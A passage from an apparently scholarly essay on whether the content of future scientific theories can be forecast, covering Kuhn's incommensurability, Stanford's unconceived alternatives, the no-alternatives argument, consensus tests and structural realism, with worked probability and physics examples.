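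A harder case is the sentence "A body can have less mass than the parts that went into it." A helium nucleus, for instance, has about 0.75 per cent less mass than two free protons and two free neutrons. Kuhn, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, points out that Newtonians choose their scale for mass so that the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. To someone who learned the word that way, the sentence sounds more like a mistake about what "mass" means than a discovery.

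Finally, there are claims that he could not have formulated. The equation E₀ = mc² equates a body's mass, multiplied by c², with the energy it has when at rest. In Newton's mechanics only differences in energy matter, and a physicist can add any constant to a body's energy without changing a single prediction. "The energy of a body at rest" therefore had no definite value that he could set equal to anything. He could have written the same symbols on paper, but they would only have recorded where he chose to put the zero of his scale. In relativity the zero is no longer free, because energy and momentum are parts of one quantity and obey

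E² − p²c² = m²c⁴,

with the same m for every observer. Seeing why m comes out the same requires new concepts of space and time. In particular, two events that are simultaneous for one observer may not be simultaneous for another. For a Newtonian, events either happen at the same time or they don't, and "simultaneous for the passenger" could only mean that they seem simultaneous to the passenger.

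Even here, a forecaster in 1900 could have come close, because all the terms Einstein used in 1905 were already available. Einstein first stated the connection between mass and energy as a claim about a change: if a body gives off energy L as radiation, its mass falls by L/c².

The old vocabulary therefore covered more of the later theory than talk of "different worlds" suggests, including most of what experimenters could check. Kuhn would have objected that the checkable sentences don't quite mean the same thing in the two theories. He denied that Newton's laws are a special case of Einstein's at low speeds, because the symbols in the simplified equations still stand for Einstein's mass, space and time. His point about meaning is fair, but it makes no difference to someone who has predicted the speed of an electron.

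### Learning a theory without translating it

Kuhn never thought that people trained in an old theory cannot understand a new one. Around 1970 he explained how they do it by comparing the two sides to language communities. According to *Kuhn on Translation* (2024), he pictured scientists on either side of a revolution recognising that they speak different languages and working to become translators. He later decided this description was wrong, and wrote that understanding another community's kinds "produces bilinguals, not translators".

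Kuhn used "translation" to mean something close to following a manual that replaces every expression in one language with an expression in the other and keeps true sentences true. A bilingual person doesn't need a manual because she has learned each language by using it. Kuhn compared this with his own work as a historian. Aristotle's writing about motion seemed like nonsense to him until he realised that the word covered all changes from one state to another, including growth. Once he had learned to use the word that way, he could follow the arguments and teach the word to his readers, but he couldn't replace it everywhere with a modern term.

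Physics students learn "force", "mass" and "weight" in much the same way. As Kuhn describes the process, they begin with words they already have for bodies, positions, speeds and accelerations. Definitions play almost no part in what follows:

1. A teacher shows them examples of forces, such as a stretched spring or a push with the hand. Motion without any force is hard to exhibit on Earth, and Kuhn remembered a teacher sliding a block of ice across a sheet of glass.
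2. They learn to measure force with a spring balance. To trust it they have to accept that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, and that the spring pulls on the weight as hard as the weight pulls on the spring.
3. They learn to measure mass by the acceleration that a known force produces, which means accepting Newton's second law, force = mass × acceleration.
4. They can then discover from observation that bodies attract each other in proportion to their masses, which completes the Newtonian meaning of "weight".

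Students learn the words and the laws together, so nobody can replace Newton's "mass" with Einstein's and keep the other words' meanings unchanged. Some students learn mass through gravity and encounter the second law afterwards as a discovery, but they end up using the words in the same way as other students.

Physicists who had grown up with Newton's mechanics learned mechanics a second time after 1905. Planck was in his late forties when he published a relativistic equation of motion in 1906. People can therefore learn a theory that they could not have written down a few years earlier.

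In Kuhn's account, students learn a theory's language from somebody who already speaks it. A forecaster has no such teacher, because nobody yet speaks the language of a theory that hasn't been invented. Einstein managed without a teacher, but only by making the discovery himself. Kuhn adds to MacIntyre's argument by explaining why the forecaster can't simply define the new terms in her old ones. If she leaves the rest of her vocabulary unchanged, her definitions may contradict it.

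### Shared reference and conceptual schemes

Israel Scheffler objected in 1967 that scientists can disagree about the same thing without sharing a concept of it. One astronomer may think of Venus as the bright star of the evening and another as the bright star of the morning. If the first says it has an atmosphere and the second denies it, they contradict each other, because they refer to the same planet. Hilary Putnam added an account of how scientists can refer to something they badly misunderstand. People attach a word such as "gold" to samples, and the word then applies to anything with the same underlying nature, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is.

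Sankey notes that Kuhn agreed with Scheffler that shared reference is enough for comparing theories. But Kuhn thought that revolutions can change reference as well as meaning. The word "planet", for example, stopped referring to the Sun. He also argued, against Putnam, that "water" has not always referred to H₂O, because chemists around 1750 treated being liquid as essential to water, whereas H₂O can also be ice or steam.

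"Mass" is harder to settle. In *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis*, Prelević (2019) follows the philosopher Alexander Bird and offers two readings that avoid Kuhn's conclusion. Newtonian mass may not exist, just as phlogiston doesn't, or Newton and Einstein may have referred to the same quantity and Newton held some false beliefs about it. Prelević also cites William Newton-Smith's objection that if the two physicists were talking about different things, their theories would not contradict each other, yet physicists treat them as rivals.

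In 1973 Hartry Field had suggested another possibility, that the Newtonian word "mass" referred partly to m and partly to m_R. The Newtonian claim that mass is the same at every speed is true only of m, while the claim that momentum is mass times velocity is true only of m_R, and nothing in Newtonian usage decided between the two. This seems the best reading of the example, since it keeps the disagreement that Newton-Smith wanted and explains why no single modern term translates the Newtonian one.

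Shared reference lets people compare theories afterwards, but it also lets them make forecasts about things whose nature they don't yet understand. A chemist in 1750 could point at a glass of water and predict that later chemists would find it to be a compound. Her forecast would have been about H₂O (at least in its liquid form), although she had no concept of hydrogen. Shared reference doesn't help with something that nobody has yet picked out by a sample or by its effects. For example, nobody in 1900 could have pointed at a wave function.

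Donald Davidson attacked the idea of rival conceptual schemes in 1974. He argued that if we could not translate anything a group of people said, we would have no evidence that they were speaking a language. If we can translate most of it, we have to assume that they agree with us about most things, and then we cannot determine whether the remaining differences are in their concepts or their beliefs. He also observed that Kuhn had explained the supposedly untranslatable ideas of earlier scientists in modern English.

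Kuhn replied by distinguishing learning a language from translating it. He had explained the old ideas by teaching his readers the old words, as one might teach them a few words of Greek. He also claimed that people need a conceptual scheme before they can have beliefs, and that the scheme is not itself a set of beliefs. A follower of Davidson can answer that an English speaker who has learned "phlogiston" is still speaking English, so English could always have expressed the idea.

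Whether Davidson was right about incommensurability makes little difference to forecasting. Even if he was, and the physics of 1930 used the same language as the physics of 1900 with some words added, a physicist in 1900 didn't have those words. Davidson's argument also needs an interpreter who has access to what both groups say, and a forecaster has no access to what future scientists will say.

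### How often new theories bring new kinds

Kuhn's examples may be good but unusual. In *Kuhn's Incommensurability Thesis* (2015), Moti Mizrahi argued that neither logic nor history gives us a good reason to accept the thesis in general. On logic, he argued that a change of reference doesn't make two vocabularies incompatible. For example, zoologists use "kid" for a young goat and other people use it for a child, but the two uses don't conflict.

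This works against anyone who infers incommensurability from changed reference alone, but not against Kuhn's later account. A speaker can add the second meaning of "kid" without changing the first because young goats and children don't overlap, whereas the two kinds of planet do.

Mizrahi's historical point is more damaging. He describes the long search for the passages that carry blood from arteries to veins. William Harvey, who argued in the seventeenth century that blood circulates, knew that it must cross from one to the other but never saw how, and he rejected the connections his opponents claimed to find. After his death, Marcello Malpighi used a microscope to see the connecting vessels in the lungs of frogs. Physiologists had rejected much of the ancient theory of the blood but kept one of its concepts and continued to work on one of its problems. Harvey's case is also a decent example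 of a forecast at level 3 (the constraints that an answer must meet), since his theory required some passage between arteries and veins before anyone could describe one.

Park (2018), in *Can Kuhn's Taxonomic Incommensurability Be an Image of Science?*, counts five examples of incommensurability in Kuhn's work and points out that Kuhn did not choose them at random. The count omits the group of terms around "phlogiston", but adding that example doesn't change the result. Kuhn described finding his cases by reading old texts until he came to passages that made no sense to him. Although this is a good way to find changes of meaning, it is a poor way to estimate how common they are.

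A defender could reply that Kuhn meant his claim to cover only some changes of theory. Mizrahi answers that the claim then has no predictive value, since knowing that two theories are rivals would not tell us whether they are incommensurable. That standard is too strict, because a doctor who knows that a drug harms some patients knows something useful, even if she can't tell which ones. But she would want to know how many patients it harms, and Kuhn gives no figure for how many changes of theory involve incommensurability.

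Park concludes that scientific revolutions have become rare and will stay rare. Part of his evidence is a sample of 40 theories that Mizrahi drew from a list of 124. Scientists still accepted 29 of them, had abandoned six and were debating five. If Kuhn answered that today's scientists are in a period of normal science and that a revolution will follow, Park would accuse him of assuming what he has to prove.

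But a theory that scientists still accept has no successor yet, so we can't use it to learn whether its successor will use new kinds. To estimate how often a forecaster will lack the words, we need to know how often scientists replace their theories and how often a replacement changes the kinds. The sample of 40 theories is evidence about the first rate, but nobody has a good estimate of the second. Park concedes that a complete survey would have to include future paradigms, whose number and contents we don't know.

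### From two known theories to an unknown one

Incommensurability is a relation between two theories, and Kuhn could establish it only by learning both. To conclude that somebody today can't state a particular claim of a future theory, one has to add several premises:

1. Scientists will replace the present theory.
2. The successor will use different kinds, and will not just give different results.
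3. The claim in question uses terms from the part of the vocabulary that changes.
4. Nobody has worked out those terms by the time of the forecast.

The first two premises are forecasts about future science, and the second is about the content of a theory. An argument from Kuhn therefore cannot show that the content of future theories is wholly unpredictable, because it would rely on the kind of prediction it rules out. It can support the narrower conclusion that some claims cannot be forecast, but only as strongly as history supports the first two premises.

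The fourth premise fails more often than one might expect. Bernhard Riemann worked out a geometry of curved spaces in 1854, about sixty years before Einstein used it in his theory of gravity. In 1870 the mathematician William Clifford suggested that the motion of matter is a change in the curvature of space. He had no evidence for this, and he left out the curvature of time, which is the main reason things fall. But he was trained in Newton's physics and still stated an idea about space that it had no place for.

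When all four premises hold, the forecaster can still use words whose meanings don't change. She can use them to describe anomalies. For example, by the 1880s astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 seconds of arc per century more than they could explain, and they could require any new theory of gravity to account for the excess. They could not tell whether explaining it would take a new theory or only an undiscovered planet. The forecaster can also predict measurements, such as the speed of an electron accelerated through 500,000 volts.

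A forecaster can also set numerical limits that any later theory must meet. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tested whether the Earth's motion through the ether shifted a pattern of light and dark bands. They expected a shift of 0.4 of a band and concluded that the real one was certainly less than a twentieth of that, or 0.02 of a band. Relativity meets this limit, although it has no ether. Physicists could carry the result over because Michelson and Morley had stated it in terms of bands of light as well as the ether.

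A forecaster should therefore rely on instrument readings where she can, and avoid terms that her own theory introduced. Her forecast may still depend on a word whose meaning later changes, because she doesn't know in advance which words will change. A careful physicist in 1900 might have avoided "ether" in a forecast, but he probably wouldn't have thought to avoid "at the same time".

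## Theories nobody has yet thought of

A forecaster can have every word needed to state the theory that scientists will adopt and still miss it, because nobody has thought of it yet. Planck's radiation formula, for example, used only symbols that physicists already had. Philosophers of science study such omissions mainly because they bear on scientific realism, but they also matter for forecasting. A forecaster who knows how often past lists of candidate theories left out the one scientists later adopted can judge how much to trust her own list.

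### From discarded theories to unimagined ones

In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed a dozen theories that scientists once counted as successful and later gave up. They included phlogiston chemistry, the ether, and the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones. He guessed that for every successful past theory whose entities we still think exist, we could find half a dozen whose entities we don't. Scientists may therefore give up today's successful theories too.

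Virmajoki (2022), in *Limits of conceivability in the study of the future*, states the conclusion of Laudan's induction as that our successful theories *may* be false, which hardly anyone would deny. A forecaster needs to know how often successful theories turn out to be false, and Laudan's ratio of half a dozen to one was a guess. His induction also ignores whether anyone already knew the replacement theory. When physicists gave up caloric in the mid-nineteenth century, they adopted the idea that heat is motion. Francis Bacon had defended that idea in 1620, so a forecaster in 1800 could have listed both theories.

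Kyle Stanford's "new induction" concerns the theories that replace accepted ones. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argued that scientists in nearly every field have repeatedly known only one or a few theories that fitted their evidence, and that later research routinely turned up very different theories that the same evidence supported equally well. He cites the sequence from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, Newton's and today's. In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (2006), he calls this repeated failure to think of the alternatives the most substantial threat to realism. He counts an alternative only if the evidence of the time supported it and scientists later took it seriously, which excludes theories that philosophers invent to make a point.

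Stanford criticizes a common way of reasoning in which scientists list the possible explanations, rule out all but one, and accept the one that is left. This works only if the right explanation was on the list. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, thinks Stanford's new induction improves on Laudan's because it also explains why science falls short. Saatsi (2015), in *Historical Inductions, Old and New*, objects that the conclusions of both inductions are stronger than the history supports.

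Magnus had earlier tried the idea on physics. *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (Muntean, 2022) reports that he asked whether the evidence available in 1780 supported special relativity as well as it supported Newton's mechanics. It more or less did, because the two theories' predictions differ by only a few parts in a billion at the speeds of planets, though nobody in 1780 could have listed relativity as a candidate theory.

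### Darwin, Galton and Weismann

Stanford's main evidence comes from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin proposed in 1868 that every cell of the body sheds tiny particles called gemmules. They circulate, multiply, collect in the reproductive cells and direct the growth of the offspring. This theory, pangenesis, explained why children resemble their parents, how a salamander regrows a leg and why a grandparent's trait can skip a generation. It also explained how children could inherit changes their parents had acquired during life, which Darwin believed they did.

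In pangenesis, a mother's hand contributes to her daughter's hand through gemmules. Modern genetics instead treats the two hands as effects of a common cause, the hereditary material that mother and daughter share. According to Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, Darwin did not see that a common-cause theory could explain the facts equally well, even after his cousin Francis Galton had presented one. Darwin called pangenesis provisional in public, but he wrote to a friend that if it was stillborn, it would someday reappear under another name.

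Galton tested pangenesis by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colours, and the offspring showed no sign of the foreign blood. In 1875 he proposed that a fertilised egg contains a "stirp", which he defined as "the sum total of the germs, gemmules or whatever they may be called" (quoted in Pearson, *Life of Francis Galton*). He thought that some of these germs develop into the body and the rest pass to the next generation. He assumed that a germ was used up once it had built part of the body, and did not consider that a cell might use its hereditary material and still keep it.

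August Weismann came closer to the modern view. He distinguished the germ-plasm, the material that passes between generations, from the rest of the body, and denied that changes to the body could affect the germ-plasm. But to explain why a muscle cell differs from a nerve cell, he supposed that dividing cells share out the hereditary material unequally, so that each type ends up with only its own part. Stanford thinks all three men missed the same idea, which Muntean identifies as gene regulation. Muscle and nerve cells carry the same genes, but different ones are active in each.

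Weismann had some evidence against unequal division. In 1891 Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete small larva. Weismann replied that cells could carry a reserve set of hereditary particles. But in 1889 Hugo de Vries had proposed that almost every cell nucleus carries the full set of these particles and that only some of them are active, which made Driesch's result unsurprising. Weismann discussed this theory in *The Germ-Plasm* but kept his own. Because he had considered and rejected an idea close to gene regulation, he is a weaker example of a failure to conceive an alternative.

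Votsis, in a review of Stanford's book, objects that three theories are too small a sample for conclusions about science as a whole. He also points out that all three mainly explained facts that people already knew. Their most impressive prediction, Weismann's claim that reproductive cells receive half of the parent cell's hereditary material, concerned a division that Edouard van Beneden had already identified. An unknown theory can easily fit so little evidence equally well, so a forecaster can learn more from these cases about young fields than about well-tested ones.

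Darwin may also have considered more theories than Stanford allows. A naturalist who spent over five years on unpublished experiments recalled that Darwin had seen the continuity of germ-plasm as a logical possibility and was anxious to rule it out. If so, Darwin had considered something close to the right theory but gave it too little probability, and reserving some probability for unknown theories would not have corrected that.

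### Reserving probability for none of the above

The earlier example of a forecaster with three rival theories, each with a credence of 0.3, left 0.1 for the possibility that all three are wrong. Suppose an experiment now gives a result that theory A made 80 per cent likely and that B and C ruled out. If she had divided all her credence among the three, she would now be certain of A. With the reserve, her credence in A depends on q, the probability of the result if none of the three is right:

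P(A | result) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × q).

If q is also 0.8, ruling out B and C raises her credence in A to 0.75 and her reserve for unknown theories from 0.10 to 0.25. If she had started with a reserve of 0.4 and a credence of 0.2 in each of A, B and C, the same result would raise A to only a third and the reserve to two thirds.

She has no good way to choose q because she doesn't know what the missing theories predict. With the smaller reserve, this matters only moderately, since A falls between 0.71 and 1 whatever q is. With the larger reserve, A could fall anywhere from 0.29 to 1, so a forecaster with a large reserve should report a range.

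The size of the reserve should come from history. One simple method is Laplace's rule of succession, which initially treats every failure rate as equally likely. If the winning theory was missing from the list in f out of n past cases, the rule gives a probability of (f + 1)/(n + 2) that it is missing now. Stanford counts the winner as missing in all three heredity cases, which gives 4/5. Adding seven similar cases in which the winner was on the list would lower the figure to 4/12, or one third. Stanford chose his cases because they contained omissions, so 4/5 is probably too high for science in general. The choice of sample, which Votsis criticizes, therefore makes a large difference to the forecast.

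### When a long search finds nothing

Failed searches for alternatives may justify reserving less probability for theories nobody has thought of. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) argued that if scientists look hard for an alternative to a theory H and don't find one, their failure counts in favour of H. Such a failure is more likely if few alternatives exist, and if few exist, H is more likely to be the right one. The conclusion follows even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, provided she isn't certain of it.

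Suppose a physicist gives a probability of 0.3 to there being few alternatives and 0.7 to there being many. She thinks H has an 80 per cent chance of being right if there are few and 10 per cent if there are many, so her credence in H is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

Decades of searching then turn up nothing. She thinks the chance of this was 0.9 if there are few alternatives and 0.3 if there are many. Her credence in H becomes

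(0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.49.

The search may also have failed because the problem is too hard. Suppose she thinks the chance of finding nothing was 1 if there are few alternatives and 0.9 if there are many. Then her credence rises only from 0.31 to about 0.33. Dawid and colleagues admit that a failed search can support "this problem is too hard for us" more than it supports H. Their proof also assumes that a problem's difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives. In *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, Herzberg (2014) identifies this assumption and proves a more general version of the theorem.

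To separate the two explanations, Dawid also considers a research programme's track record. If it has repeatedly produced theories whose predictions came true, its scientists were probably not picking at random from a large number of possible theories. He argues in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) that the failed search and the track record together can give a theory significant support. A third argument appeals to theories that unexpectedly explain things they were not designed to. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) quotes the requirement that at least two of these arguments apply, and calls unconceived alternatives the obvious weak point of the argument from failed searches.

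Dawid and colleagues' best example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles have mass. From the 1980s particle physicists believed that nothing else could account for their data, so they expected the Large Hadron Collider to find some form of it, though they were not as confident in any particular version. This was a good forecast at level 4, and it succeeded because they stated it in general terms.

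For two centuries, Newton's theory of gravity had no serious rival and a long record of successful predictions, including the position of Neptune in 1846. By Dawid's standards, a physicist in 1850 had excellent reason to trust it everywhere, yet general relativity later replaced it. One such case doesn't refute an argument about probabilities, but Dawid's argument would have given its strongest support to a theory that failed.

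Tushar Menon argued that the support is significant only if scientists set the starting probabilities to implausible values. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the necessary values are plausible in a successful field. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, holds that the proof cannot convince an empiricist who doesn't already accept that anything other than observation can support a theory.

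Dawid and colleagues count two theories as one if they make the same predictions, as do standard quantum mechanics and David Bohm's version, in which particles always have definite positions. A failed search for alternatives therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of entities to another when both would produce the same observations, which further limits its use in predicting a theory's content.

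### The growth of science since 1950

Ludwig Fahrbach argued in 2011 that Laudan's cases come from the wrong period. He estimated from numbers of articles and scientists that the amount of scientific work has long doubled every 15 to 20 years. If it doubles every 20 years, work done before 1950 makes up only an eighth of the total by 2010. Fahrbach used the cautious figure that at least 80 per cent of all scientific work has been done since 1950, and claimed that the most successful theories were stable throughout that time. Most of the history of science, weighted by work done instead of by years, would then contain no overthrow of a highly successful theory.

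K. Brad Wray replied in 2013 that earlier scientists could have argued the same way. If science had been growing at that rate in the nineteenth century, a physicist in 1900, five years before relativity, could have said that seven eighths of all research dated from after 1840 and that Newton's mechanics had survived all of it. Fahrbach can answer that today's best theories have passed more severe tests, but then his argument rests on the tests, and the growth figures add little.

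The number of papers that apply a theory overstates how often it has been tested, and few of their authors were looking for a replacement. Realists such as Peter Godfrey-Smith reply that modern scientific communities are larger and better connected, so they should explore more of the possibilities. Stanford agrees that these communities are better at testing theories, but thinks they are worse at inventing fundamentally new ones. Funding, specialisation and the organisation of large projects make it risky to work against the accepted view.

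If Stanford is right, the no-alternatives argument is much weaker, because scientists who rarely look for alternatives will probably find none, however many exist. It is hard to tell whether he is right. Counting new theories would not settle the question, since a mature field might produce few because few good ones remain.

### Restricting the argument by field

Novick and Scholl accept Stanford's criticism of inferring a theory from how well it explains the facts, but they deny that biologists rely on such inferences. Most of Darwin's contemporaries refused to accept pangenesis, although they could see how much it explained. George Henry Lewes praised it as a provisional way of grouping facts but complained that every part of it was an inference. Federico Delpino, who disagreed with Lewes about the nature of life, listed the unknown properties that Darwin had given his gemmules and made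 the same complaint.

They wanted evidence that gemmules exist and can do what Darwin claimed, beyond the fact that gemmules would explain heredity if they did. Novick and Scholl call this the *vera causa* (true cause) ideal and trace how twentieth-century biologists came to satisfy it. In 1916 Calvin Bridges studied fruit flies in which a mother's two X chromosomes had failed to separate, so that some eggs received both and others none. Offspring with both showed all her X-linked traits, and offspring that got their only X from the father showed none. The eggs had the same parentage except for the X, so Bridges could attribute the difference in traits to it.

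In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues used purified DNA to change a bacterium from one type to another. Sceptics suspected that traces of protein were responsible. By 1955 the samples contained no more than 0.02 per cent protein and still transformed bacteria. One critic suggested that the DNA merely protected an active protein, so unconceived alternatives had not disappeared. But by then the alternatives were narrow, and experimenters knew how to look for them. The extract would still have transformed bacteria even if biologists had been completely wrong about the mechanism.

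So a forecaster should decide claim by claim how much probability to reserve for theories nobody has thought of. The claim that the X chromosome carries a gene for eye colour in this fly needs very little, while a theory of how the universe began needs more because nobody can isolate or vary the causes involved. Novick and Scholl offer this reply to Stanford only for biology, and it leaves fundamental physics mostly open to his argument.

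Muntean suggests another way to shorten the list without experiments. If scientists expect two theories to be unified, any alternative to one must also be consistent with the evidence for the other, which rules out some alternatives that nobody has thought of. However, this expectation is itself a forecast about future science, so it can shorten the list only to the extent that the forecast is secure.

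### Vickers's test of consensus

Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, offered a more general test in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022). He thinks a scientific claim will last if at least 95 per cent of the relevant scientists would state it as a plain fact, and if those scientists form a large, international community with diverse points of view. The claims that smoking causes cancer and that the continents move both pass this test.

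Vickers chose agreement among scientists as his criterion because he doubts that outsiders can judge the evidence. Early in the nineteenth century, Johann Friedrich Meckel predicted that mammal embryos would have gill slits, because he believed that embryos of higher animals pass through the forms of lower ones. Heinrich Rathke found such slits in 1825. An outsider might have taken this success as strong support for Meckel's theory, which was wrong. Specialists can weigh such a result against everything else they know.

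Vickers argues that continental drift is not a counterexample, because the many geologists who rejected it for decades after Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912 never reached the required consensus. Wegener had prominent supporters, including Alexander du Toit in South Africa and Arthur Holmes in Britain, and the opposition was strongest in the United States. Vickers requires the community to be international because a poll of American geologists alone might have given a misleading answer. He is much more cautious about fundamental physics, where he thinks unconceived alternatives are a special danger.

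The test is hard to check against history because nobody polled the geologists of 1930. Critics can object that a defender could excuse any failed consensus by saying that it fell short of 95 per cent or that the community wasn't diverse enough. The test also has a short record, like Fahrbach's stable period, because few scientific communities were large and international before the middle of the twentieth century. To make future checks easier, Vickers and colleagues in 2023 invited 20,085 scientists in 12 countries to say whether science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19, and 6,807 replied. Repeated surveys could eventually show how often claims above the threshold fail.

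Crystals are a difficult case. Until the 1980s, crystallographers around the world took it as settled that the atoms in a crystal form a repeating pattern, which rules out fivefold symmetry. In 1982 Dan Shechtman found a metal alloy with this symmetry, and in 1992 the crystallographers' international union changed its definition of a crystal. Vickers could reply that the mathematics still holds for repeating patterns and that only the definition changed. But researchers had also believed that no such solid existed, and probably at least 95 per cent of them would have said so.

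Agreement among 95 per cent of scientists also doesn't mean that a claim has a 95 per cent probability of being true. Scientists in a field share textbooks, teachers and evidence, so they can all overlook the same possibility. Boaz Miller argued in 2013 that a consensus is good evidence of knowledge only when knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. Vickers's demand for diversity partly addresses that concern. Vickers's test is most useful for identifying present claims that later science will keep, but it can't be used to predict what that science will add.

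### Imagined sciences and the structure of change

A forecaster might look for theories nobody has thought of by imagining how science could have developed differently. Virmajoki doubts that this helps much, and takes one reason from the philosopher Luca Tambolo. A historian who wants to write a plausible alternative history of science has to rely on present science to decide what researchers would have observed at each step. If Robert Millikan had not measured the electron's charge, for example, we expect that somebody else would have measured identical electrons and found the same value. The imagined history therefore comes to resemble the actual one. Scenarios of future science have the same bias, because the people who write them use present science to judge what is plausible.

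Virmajoki's other limit comes from a dispute about whether science had to turn out roughly as it did. Those who think so challenge their opponents to produce an actual, equally successful alternative science. Bohm's quantum mechanics is the best candidate, since it makes the same predictions as the standard theory. But as the philosopher Léna Soler points out, a defender of inevitability can always say that physicists will eventually find grounds to choose between the two. She adds that funders and scientists rarely support several rival theories at once, so the lack of finished alternatives may partly reflect what people chose to fund.

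If the challenge applied to future theories, nobody could justifiably call a new theory possible until someone had developed it. This resembles MacIntyre's argument about the wheel but is less convincing. A forecaster can give some probability to a theory missing from her list without describing it, but she needs evidence that such lists have been incomplete in the past. Stanford's cases provide some.

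In *Theoretical Structures in the Estimating the Futures of Science* (2021), Virmajoki proposes first choosing a general account of how science changes, then working out which futures it allows, and only then looking for evidence about the details. Kuhn's account allows radical breaks, but structural realism rules them out because it expects the mathematical structure of successful theories to survive. *Future of Science. How to Build and Assess Scenarios?* stresses that the aim is to set out possible futures, not to predict which will happen.

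A forecaster can go one step further and put probabilities on the accounts. Suppose she gives 0.7 to gradual change in her field over the next 30 years and 0.3 to a radical break. She thinks the chance that the winning theory is missing from her list is 0.1 under gradual change and 0.6 after a break. Her reserve should then be

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25.

She still has to estimate the 0.7 and the 0.3 from the same disputed history. But in this calculation most of her reserve comes from the possibility of a break, so studying how often her field has had one would help her more than refining her list of theories.

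## What a current theory says about its successor

Even if a forecaster's list of candidate theories leaves out the right one, she knows that the missing theory will have to agree with the measurements the present theory gets right. Sometimes she can also calculate where the present theory must stop working. Particle physicists have used such calculations to predict that they would find something new below a certain energy.

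### The correspondence requirement

The correspondence requirement is the demand that a new theory reproduce the old theory's successful results where the old theory worked. Niels Bohr used it in 1913 to build his theory of the hydrogen atom. He assumed that the electron can have only the energies −hcR/n², for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where h is Planck's constant, c the speed of light and R a constant that spectroscopists had measured. An electron that drops from level n to the level below emits light of frequency

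cR/(n − 1)² − cR/n²,

which is close to 2cR/n³ when n is large.

In the older physics, an electron emits light at the frequency with which it circles the nucleus. Bohr required the frequency of the emitted light to agree with this orbital frequency for large n, where the levels are so close together that they are nearly continuous. The two frequencies differ by a factor of three at n = 2, but by only about 1.5 per cent at n = 100. From this requirement, Bohr derived R in terms of Planck's constant and the electron's mass and charge. His value agreed with the measured one roughly within the uncertainty in those constants at the time.

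In 1971 the philosopher of science Heinz Post, drawing on three centuries of physics and chemistry, argued that any acceptable new theory should explain why its predecessor succeeded, and that scientists use this demand to construct theories as well as to test them. He also predicted that the ordering of the chemical elements would survive any revolution in fundamental physics. The order had already survived one change in the basis for it. Nineteenth-century chemists arranged the elements by atomic weight, with a few exceptions such as tellurium, which they put before the lighter iodine. After 1913 they used the charge of the nucleus, which removed the need for exceptions and left the order almost unchanged.

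Phlogiston chemistry is a problem for Post because its successor dropped its explanation of why metals resemble one another. He could reply that the explanation was never well confirmed, but a forecaster needs to know in advance which successes count as well confirmed. *Heuristics and the generalized correspondence principle* (1991) examines how physicists used the principle in creating quantum mechanics, and concludes that it needs qualification and has limited scope.

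The requirement is most useful in mathematical physics, where we can calculate how closely two theories agree. For a body of mass m moving at speed v, special relativity gives the kinetic energy

K = mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1) = ½mv² + (3/8)mv⁴/c² + …

The first term is Newton's formula, and the second is (3/4)v²/c² times the first. This correction is under eight parts in a billion at the Earth's orbital speed and 0.75 per cent at a tenth of the speed of light. But an electron accelerated through 500,000 volts has 2.6 times the energy that Newton's formula gives for its speed. The possible change in the meaning of "mass" doesn't affect the comparison, because an experimenter can stop the electrons and measure the heat they produce.

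A physicist in 1900 could have written the unknown formula for kinetic energy as K = ½mv²(1 + av²/c² + …) and left the number a open. If observations at the Earth's orbital speed had confirmed Newton's formula to one part in a million, a could have been anything between −100 and 100. In relativity a is 3/4, and the correspondence requirement gave no reason to prefer that value.

### Fresnel's equations and structural realism

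Structural realists expect a successor to keep a successful theory's mathematical structure as well as agree with it numerically, even when it discards the theory's entities. The philosopher John Worrall defended this view in 1989.

Worrall's main case was Augustin Fresnel's work in the early 1820s on how much light a surface reflects. Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in an elastic ether. Suppose a ray meets a glass surface at an angle i, measured from the perpendicular, and continues inside the glass at an angle t. If the light vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the rays, the glass reflects the fraction

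sin²(i − t)/sin²(i + t)

of its energy. If the light vibrates within that plane, the fraction is tan²(i − t)/tan²(i + t). For ordinary glass and a ray arriving at 45 degrees, these come to about 9.2 and 0.8 per cent.

In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell described light as changing electric and magnetic fields. Fresnel's two formulas also follow from Maxwell's theory. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept the formulas. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure.

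Critics object that we can see this continuity only because we know what survived. In 1825, nothing marked Fresnel's formulas as the part of his theory that would last. Maxwell was sure that space contains a material substance, so he would probably have predicted that physicists would keep the ether. The rule that speeds add, w = u + v, was as much a mathematical structure as Fresnel's formulas, yet it survived only as an approximation for low speeds. Kyle Stanford similarly complains that realists tend to identify the trustworthy parts of old theories by checking which parts are still in use.

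A structural realist can answer by stating in advance how to choose which parts of a theory to expect to survive. One reasonable rule is to trust relations between directly measured quantities, within the range measured. In 1825, this rule would have correctly selected Fresnel's formulas, which relate angles to brightness, and left out the ether's elasticity, which nobody had measured except by assuming that light was a vibration in the ether. It would also have selected the addition of speeds, but only for the speeds that people had tested.

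This makes structural realism usable for forecasting, though it supports weaker predictions than Worrall's example suggests. In that example, Fresnel's formulas passed into Maxwell's theory unchanged. More often the old equations become approximations, as Newton's did, and a forecaster can't use the selection rule to work out how far beyond the tested range they will hold.

### Theories that hold up to a certain energy

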